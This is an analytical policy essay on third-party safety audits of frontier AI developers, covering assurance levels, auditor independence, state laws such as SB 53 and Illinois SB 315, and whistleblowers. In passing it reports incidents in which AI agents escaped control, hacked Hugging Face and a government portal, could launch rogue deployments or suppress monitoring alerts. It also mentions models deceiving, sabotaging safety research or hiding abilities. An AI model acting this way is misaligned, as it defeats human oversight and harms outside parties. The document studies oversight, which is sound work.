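Companies can approach each of the six questions differently, which makes reviews hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues instead combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). With black-box access, an auditor can send requests to a model and read its answers. Gray-box access includes some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access includes its weights.

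| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can detect | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
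| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, and interviews across the company | Careless practice and broken policies in the areas examined; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
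| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might, for example, be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best. An AAL-2 auditor relies less on the company's statements and looks beyond a single system, which matters more as models become more dangerous.

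They don't recommend more because of cost and feasibility. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. With significant investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

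The difference between the first two levels is especially large for internal deployment. At AAL-1, findings about company procedures apply only to the system under audit, so the auditor might confirm that staff had reviewed the flagship model and learn nothing about 20 internal variants. An AAL-2 auditor would look more widely but would still assume that the areas sampled were representative and that the company wasn't actively deceiving them. Neither audit could be relied on to catch a developer that skipped reviews without leaving a record. An AAL-3 audit would be much more likely to do so, but it isn't yet available.

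Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief, has an interest in this proposal because he founded AVERI, a think tank that promotes such audits. Some of his co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier models. AVERI doesn't intend to become a large audit firm, and Brundage told Fortune (2026) that existing accounting and testing firms, or startups, could do the work.

### The audits done so far

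No frontier developer appears to have had a company-wide safety audit with published results. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, but neither seems to have published the findings of one. METR has done most of the published work that is closest to a company-wide audit. It accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it model access and free usage.

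Brundage and colleagues count METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR later assessed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers, who had seen the unredacted text, found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had the widest scope. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR therefore assessed company practices as well as models, but only for the danger that AI agents might cause harm inside the company.

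| Published | Company | What METR examined | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Methods for testing gpt-oss, models whose weights OpenAI released | A summary of METR's recommendations and OpenAI's response |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | The pilot sabotage report | A full review |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Reviews of two versions of the report |
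| May 2026 | Anthropic | One section of the February Risk Report | Original and updated reviews |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Risks from AI agents used internally | One report covering all four companies |

Anthropic appears in four of the five rows, which reflects its willingness to admit reviewers but doesn't show that its practices are better than its rivals'. METR also investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, but that inquiry covered a single incident. AVERI planned its own pilot audits when it launched, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*.

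### Conclusions that allow a comparison

The Frontier Risk Report covered four rival companies, but the public conclusion in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is about "AI companies" as a group. It states that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Readers can't tell which company monitored its agents best, or whether one was much better protected than another. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), mentions a private report for each company.

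The companies could also approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Reporting on the companies as a group may have helped persuade four rivals to take part, since any company that expected to come last in a public ranking would have had a reason to refuse.

Even an auditor who reports on a single company can phrase the result in ways that rule out comparison. Suppose an auditor checks 150 internal deployments, finds that three skipped the required review, and decides that this isn't serious enough to count as "material". All four of these conclusions would be true:

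| Published conclusion | What a customer can compare |
|---|---|
| "An independent firm reviewed our compliance." | Nothing, because the company might have failed |
| "The auditor found no material non-compliance." | Little, unless rivals' auditors looked as hard and used the same definition of "material" |
| "The company followed its framework in all material respects." | Whether each company kept its own promises, but not how strict they were |
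| "We picked 150 of 5,000 deployments at random from access logs, and 147 had a review before first use." | The failure rate at any company audited in the same way |

Customers would still need to allow for chance. If a rival's auditor found one skipped review among 150, the rival's failure rate would appear to be a third of the first company's. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 5.7% at the first company and from almost zero to 3.7% at the rival. Customers would also need to know how thorough each company's reviews were.

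A two-part conclusion is easy to quote selectively. Anthropic could accurately advertise that METR agreed the risk was very low, while a critic could accurately report that METR found the company's evidence inadequate. METR reduced this problem by grading the main claims separately in a table, with columns for the reasoning, the information provided and whether METR agreed. If METR graded other developers' claims on the same scale, readers could see which companies had supported their conclusions and which had only reached plausible ones.

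Auditors also need to state the assurance level beside their findings. A company whose auditors spend six months and find 12 problems may be safer than a rival whose auditors spend three weeks and find none. Without the levels, customers would probably prefer the rival, and other companies would learn to keep their audits short.

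## Who chooses, pays and licenses the auditor

Customers who read an audit's conclusion need to know who hired the auditor as well as what the auditor examined. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can get a lenient report without bribing anyone, by threatening to hire someone else next year.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor expects $1 million of profit from future work for a developer, and reporting a serious failure would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. An honest report then costs the auditor $500,000 in expected profit. If exposure of a lenient report would cost it $4 million of profit from other clients, the auditor expects to earn more by being lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 12.5%. A government can raise that chance by having someone repeat a share of the audits. It can also choose the auditor instead of letting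 the developer choose, so that an honest report no longer puts future work at risk.

### An experiment with polluting factories in India

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator let four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, test a different arrangement over two years. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

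The experiment covered 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutes revisited a random fifth of these factories and repeated the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

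Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval to do this work, so licensing alone had not made them honest while the factories chose and paid them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Its auditors also took measurements that a second engineer could repeat. A second auditor could likewise check the records behind an AI auditor's finding that 147 of 150 internal deployments had a proper review. A finding that a company's safeguards are "adequate" is harder to re-check, because two honest auditors might disagree. The factories also answered to a regulator that could punish them, which gave them a reason to respond when the reports became more accurate.

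### Shopping for a favourable verdict

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could shop for the credit rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat this mistake, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

Shopping can work even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer's security is poor, but auditors' judgement varies enough that any one of them has a 20% chance of passing it. If the developer hires three auditors and publishes only the best result, its chance of having a pass to publish is:

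1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Readers who see one favourable report can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the third. Requiring companies to publish the result of every audit they commission would remove the advantage of repeated attempts, provided the rule also covered informal trial audits.

Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. But a pool does little if the company still chooses its auditor, since the auditor needs to please the company to be chosen again. Gujarat changed both how auditors were paid and how they were chosen.

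### Pressure on AI evaluators

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being cautious so that companies will give them access again. According to CalMatters, METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

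METR doesn't accept payment for its reviews, so it has no fee to lose. But it can't do the work without access to models and records, which the companies control. A shared pool of money wouldn't remove this dependence. Removing it would require a legal right of access for evaluators or a penalty for companies that shut them out.

An auditor can depend on the company it audits for the tools it needs, as METR did when it investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for OpenAI's models, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators needed the credits because they used one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who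 wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and the free credits, which it couldn't have spent on salaries, aren't evidence that it was lenient. But the work took six days instead of the planned two, so a company that supplied only enough credits for two days could have limited what the investigators found without refusing them anything. An evaluator with its own computing budget could decide when to stop, and could have a rival company's model read some of the messages to check the first model's account.

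More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 proposing that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Having several evaluators would reduce the damage from one lenient review, as long as the company can't choose which reviews to publish.

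### What the rules require so far

The table compares three state laws with a voluntary agreement. Under all four, the company appears to keep the choice of auditor.

| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor may see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 | The company, if it wants a state-designated verifier | The company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | Whatever the company agrees to show | The state's criteria for verifiers, but no required findings about companies |
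| California's AB 1405 | The company, from a state registry | The company may pay "reasonable compensation" | Whatever the company agrees to show, though the auditor must report material gaps | The auditor's registration details, but not necessarily the audit report |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Enough to judge compliance with the law and the controls behind it | A summary and a redacted report |
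| White House Accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No legal right of access | No legal duty to publish |

SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". According to the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are free of control by the companies they assess. The state can suspend or terminate a designation over conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity or conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity. Each designated auditor must report to the state every year on its methods and any changes to its funding, but it doesn't have to include what it found at any company.

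Legislators removed a more dangerous incentive from SB 813 before it passed. In an early version, certification by a designated body would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage caused by a model. A later draft instead presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but let plaintiffs try to rebut this. Either version would have given companies a strong reason to seek a lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq suggests that courts may still treat an audit as a mitigating factor, so some of this incentive remains.

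AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who audits the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. These rules would probably cover an audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not METR's tests of what a model can do. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from January 1, 2029 must be registered with the state. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the company beyond reasonable pay, or audit a system it helped to design. It also may not assign anyone to the audit who had a material role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months.

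The rule on future jobs is weaker. Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final text bars a person from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, but lets them apply the day after it ends. An auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer has a reason to judge it leniently. The longer ban would have weakened that reason, but it might also have deterred some of the few people with the right skills.

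AB 1405 requires an auditor to report whether the company followed its internal safety standards and to list any material gaps in the evidence or access. This report would be useful to outsiders, but the auditor gives it to the company, which doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. A company could therefore collect several reports and show customers the best one.

Governor Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026 brought both laws forward. The state must now publish the criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027 and complete key work on the registry by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

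Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to be audited. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Every year the auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The law requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), to be free from specified conflicts of interest.

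The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Lawyers' accounts differ on which version the state receives. Levi and colleagues write that the developer sends the redacted version to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state receives the full report. Officials who see only the redacted version can't judge whether the developer removed dangerous details or embarrassing ones.

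Developers will have reasons to prefer a bland report. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in lawsuits and show regulators where to look, and advises companies to review how legal privilege applies. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory, which would help an honest developer fix its problems early. It would also let a developer find out how strict an auditor is before hiring it for the mandatory audit.

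The penalty for skipping a first audit may be too low. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost at least $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save about as much as it lost in penalties. Skipping the audit would also attract attention, because everyone would know when the report was due.

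The Illinois law already lets the state's emergency agency charge large frontier developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could extend that fee to pay for the audits and have the agency choose the auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not legally binding. President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Any pressure to keep these promises would have to come from the public, the President or other signatories.

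An AI company's safety auditor could be more independent if a board committee hired it. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required listed companies to have a committee of independent directors hire and oversee the financial auditor, so that managers would no longer choose who checked their accounts. This arrangement suits financial audits because directors represent shareholders, who lose money when the accounts are false, but it suits AI safety less well because most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who own no shares.

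Congress is considering a stricter model, the FRONTIER Act, under which a federal official would license verifiers (Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act section by section*, 2026). Each "very large" frontier developer would have to hire a licensed verifier itself, to assess on an ongoing basis whether the developer's safety framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

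### California's proposal to assign auditors

In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report Newsom's order called for. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The Governor of California names the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

The report recommends mandatory independent oversight by licensed auditors. The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical expertise. This is stricter than AB 1405's registry, which an auditor can join by filing the required information. The report also recommends giving regulators auditors' unredacted findings, which would avoid the uncertainty over Illinois's law.

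Its proposal on selection is more cautious, saying only that the state should "consider" having officials assign evaluations to auditors so that companies no longer hire their own, according to CalMatters. Of all these recommendations, this one is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it's the only one that would keep a lenient report from helping an auditor win its next contract. The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. The state would then already handle some of the money, though companies would still pay the auditors.

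None of this is binding until legislators pass it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra doesn't mention auditors in the response CalMatters quotes. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but didn't endorse having the state assign auditors.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a law that would give evaluators the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Evaluators would have to publish a review that included any disagreement with the developer's main claims and their view of the developer's redactions. They would protect confidential information but could otherwise publish freely, even about how the developer treated them. If a state adopted these terms and also assigned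 the auditors, companies would have much less influence over what auditors conclude and whether it is published.

The European Union already chooses some independent experts itself. On June 1, 2026, it established a scientific panel of 60 of them under the EU AI Act, TNW reports. The panel doesn't audit every developer, but it can issue an alert about a model that poses a specific risk to the EU, which lets the European Commission use its powers to investigate.

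### Objections to mandatory and assigned audits

Few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer. Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, conclude in guidelines for policymakers that evaluators need expertise in fields from cybersecurity to mental health. They also want audits to cover the incentives inside a company. A law limited to catastrophic risk needs fewer kinds of expert, but probably still more people than are available. Assigning auditors doesn't worsen the shortage, because who chooses them doesn't change how many are needed. Illinois's 2028 deadline gives accounting firms and specialists a reason to start training staff.

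Auditors' independence is also harder to protect because there are so few large developers to audit. If there are perhaps five, a specialist auditor that offends one could lose a fifth of its market. A large accounting firm can afford to lose an AI client, but it's less likely to know where to look for a hidden model. Assigning auditors to developers would help specialists most, because no single developer could then take their work away.

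The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, arguing that no objective standards existed for judging auditors. Citizen Portal reports that its representative told legislators a registry without such standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. In Illinois, the technology trade group TechNet was similarly concerned that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Both objections are fair for questions such as whether a safeguard is adequate, but weaker when an auditor can check dated records to see whether a developer carried out a review it had promised. The need for subjective judgement is also a reason not to let companies choose their own auditors, since they could pick ones whose judgement suits them.

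Cost is a less convincing objection for companies of this size. A $1 million audit would cost a developer above the $500 million threshold at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Re-checking a fifth of the audits, as in Gujarat, would add about one audit a year for an industry of five developers, or $200,000 per developer. Technical tests and investigations could cost more, since METR used $400,000 in credits for a single incident. These figures also leave out engineers' time, and an annual audit could take up a good deal of it.

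State assignment could also replace one kind of capture with another. Officials might favour auditors with political connections or send the harshest ones to companies they dislike. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise the state to include engineers from competing AI companies, who understand the technology but have an interest in lenient criteria. Random assignment from a list of qualified auditors would give officials less control over any one audit, though they would still decide who was on the list.

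A company might reasonably object to giving a particular auditor access to its most sensitive systems. The state could draw three names at random and let the company strike one for a stated conflict of interest or security concern. With so few auditors in the market, even one strike gives the company some influence, so the state should publish the reason for each strike and how often each company strikes a name.

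In his order, Newsom also asked whether verifiers should work on site at developers. On-site verifiers would see more of a company's daily practice than an auditor who visits once a year, but they might come to see its staff as colleagues. Rotating them every year or two would reduce that risk, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company worked.

Mandatory audits can also lead both companies and auditors to do less. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, and that evaluators then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Auditors who compete for contracts have a similar incentive, because many companies will want the cheapest and least disruptive audit that meets the rules. California's ban on linking a verifier's pay to the result doesn't prevent this, because a lenient auditor can take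 a fixed fee and still get hired again. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. If auditors also had to publish how many records they checked and what the company refused to show them, others could at least recognise a lenient audit.

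## What happens when a published safety claim is false

Even a strict audit puts little pressure on a company that loses nothing when its claims turn out to be false. The unraveling argument assumes that nobody can lie. If Grossman's apple seller could exaggerate without penalty, buyers would ignore his claims, and an honest seller would gain nothing by speaking.

In the earlier example, a developer advertised internal reviews that would cost $2 million a year, and exposure of a false claim would cost it $10 million. Lying therefore saved money unless the chance of exposure was above 20%. A legal penalty adds to the cost of exposure, but a $1 million fine, the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53, would lower that threshold only to about 18%. If the chance of exposure were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $30 million to make lying more expensive than doing the reviews.

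### SB 53's ban on false statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so a claim in an interview or a sales pitch could violate it.

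The California Legislature exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a head of security announces that reviewers check every model before staff use it. She believes this, so she spoke in good faith, but she has never looked at the access logs, and a court might decide that she had no reasonable basis for the claim. The exception therefore gives companies a reason to check their claims before making them. The exception is harder to apply to a judgement such as "the risk is very low", because the industry has no settled standard for what a reasonable developer would conclude.

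The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a large developer that violates its framework can face a penalty even if it believed it was complying.

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. A rival that loses customers to a false claim can complain to the Attorney General but can't sue for the penalty.

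The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to the $1 million cap. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). That is about $76,000 a minute, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. For a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold, it equals about 17 hours of revenue.

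The law has no rule for counting violations, which could matter more than the cap. If a developer promised to review every internal deployment and skipped 100 reviews, a court might count one failure to follow the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or 100 violations, with penalties totaling up to $100 million.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

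Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without required safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

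OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. On its reading, a model needs these safeguards only if it combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxies.

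The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous at all.

These critics had a history with OpenAI. Encode helped draft SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both Calvin and the Midas Project in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Calvin called this intimidation, while OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. But whatever the critics' motives, anyone can check their accusation by reading the framework and the system card.

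OpenAI's reading may be correct, but its caution was uneven. It assumed the model had dangerous cyber abilities because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because its proxy tests hadn't found any. The timing of the clarification is a bigger problem, because a framework barely constrains a release if the developer can use a document released with the model to decide what the framework means. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a "material modification" of its framework, but doesn't specify whether a clarification counts as one.

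The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling appears to have followed, so other developers don't know whether the same defence would work for them. Even a short public decision clearing OpenAI would have helped them, and helped readers judge how far to rely on such wording.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both what it promised and what it did. If a developer lied about how many people could copy its model weights, an outside group would have nothing to compare the claim with.

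### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of November 16, 2026 concerns the hidden practice of how OpenAI controls its models during testing. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. He claims the company actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of their attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it.

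The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53, and news reports describe no separate claim under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. A public nuisance is something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was one of the unlawful practices under the Unfair Competition Law, since SB 53 leaves remedies under existing laws intact.

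The older laws probably suit this case better. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks, so it may not apply to a general assurance about testing. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek only a fine against a developer. Under the older laws, he is asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking it to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

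He also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million users who had read a misleading assurance, the total would be $5 billion. As with SB 53, the total depends far more on how violations are counted than on the amount per violation.

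Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

California Attorney General Bonta had tried to get answers from OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to provide information. His *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), published at the start of October, describes an inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks more broadly. Bonta says the subpoena produced little.

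*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes this and points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics. A company spokesperson also objected that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested any of the allegations.

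Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery in the case, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That would give the public some of the information an audit would. But Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley lawsuits, warns that this will happen only if the case isn't settled before trial.

Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, but they can ask a judge to order changes. If their case reaches discovery, lawyers could ask all five rivals the same questions and compare the answers, which they couldn't do in a lawsuit against one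 company.

### Employees who know that a claim is false

Both lawsuits followed an attack that had already become public. When nothing has visibly gone wrong, the company's own staff are the most likely to know that a safety claim is false.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused of wrongdoing.

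These protections are fairly strong in court. An employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also block the punishment while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order.

The definition's main weakness is that it leaves out some people who are well placed to notice problems. An engineer who runs the computing clusters might see staff using a model that nobody has reviewed, but wouldn't be covered if managing safety risk isn't part of the job. Contractors are also left out because they aren't employees, even though the contractors who tested Anthropic's models were well placed to notice that the biological-weapons filters weren't running.

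Employees outside the definition still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects staff who report violations of law to the government. SB 53 made that law more useful by turning a large developer's broken framework promise into a legal violation. The difference between the two laws appears when a practice is dangerous but legal:

| Who reports to the Attorney General | The company broke its framework | The company is creating a catastrophic danger but breaking no law |
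|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for safety risks | SB 53 and the general law protect them | SB 53 protects them |
| Any other employee | The general law protects them | Probably no protection |
| Contractor | SB 53 doesn't protect them | SB 53 doesn't protect them |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. "Illusion" seems too strong for employees who do qualify, or for anyone reporting a clear breach of a framework, but it is fairer for an engineer who sees a danger the framework doesn't mention.

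Whistleblowers also do little to inform the public directly. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised totals. Customers and rivals may therefore learn that a claim was false only if a report leads to a lawsuit. Even so, whistleblowers make lying riskier, because anyone who knows the truth might report it. If ten employees know that a claim is false and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 26%.

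### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

A company can avoid making false claims by keeping its promises or by promising less. SB 53 makes it easy to promise less, because a framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. Vague promises also weaken whistleblower protection, since an employee can't easily report that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" care.

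SB 53's fines alone give companies little reason to make fewer or vaguer promises. Suppose a developer makes 40 specific promises and has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. It has a 55% chance of breaking at least one, and on average would break 0.8 a year. Even if the state discovered every breach and sought the maximum fine of $1 million for each, the expected cost would be $800,000 a year. Cutting the list to ten promises would save $600,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. If the maximum were $100 million per violation, the same cut would save up to $60 million. Higher fines would do more to deter lies, but they would also give honest companies a stronger reason to write vaguely unless the law exempted accidental breaches.

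Bad publicity and other lawsuits can cost more than the fines, and some evidence suggests companies are becoming cautious. OpenAI defended the release of GPT-5.3-Codex by pointing to ambiguous wording in its framework, so companies drafting frameworks can see the advantage of ambiguity. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic introduced its voluntary policy, whose security goals are explicitly not "hard commitments". Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's candour against it. According to the Associated Press, he cites the company's own report that agents deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts.

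This evidence doesn't prove that liability was the cause. Four companies also weakened their pledges to pause development, but competition explains that at least as well, because pausing while rivals continue could cost far more than any SB 53 fine. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. Anthropic disclosed its missing filters eight months after the penalties took effect.

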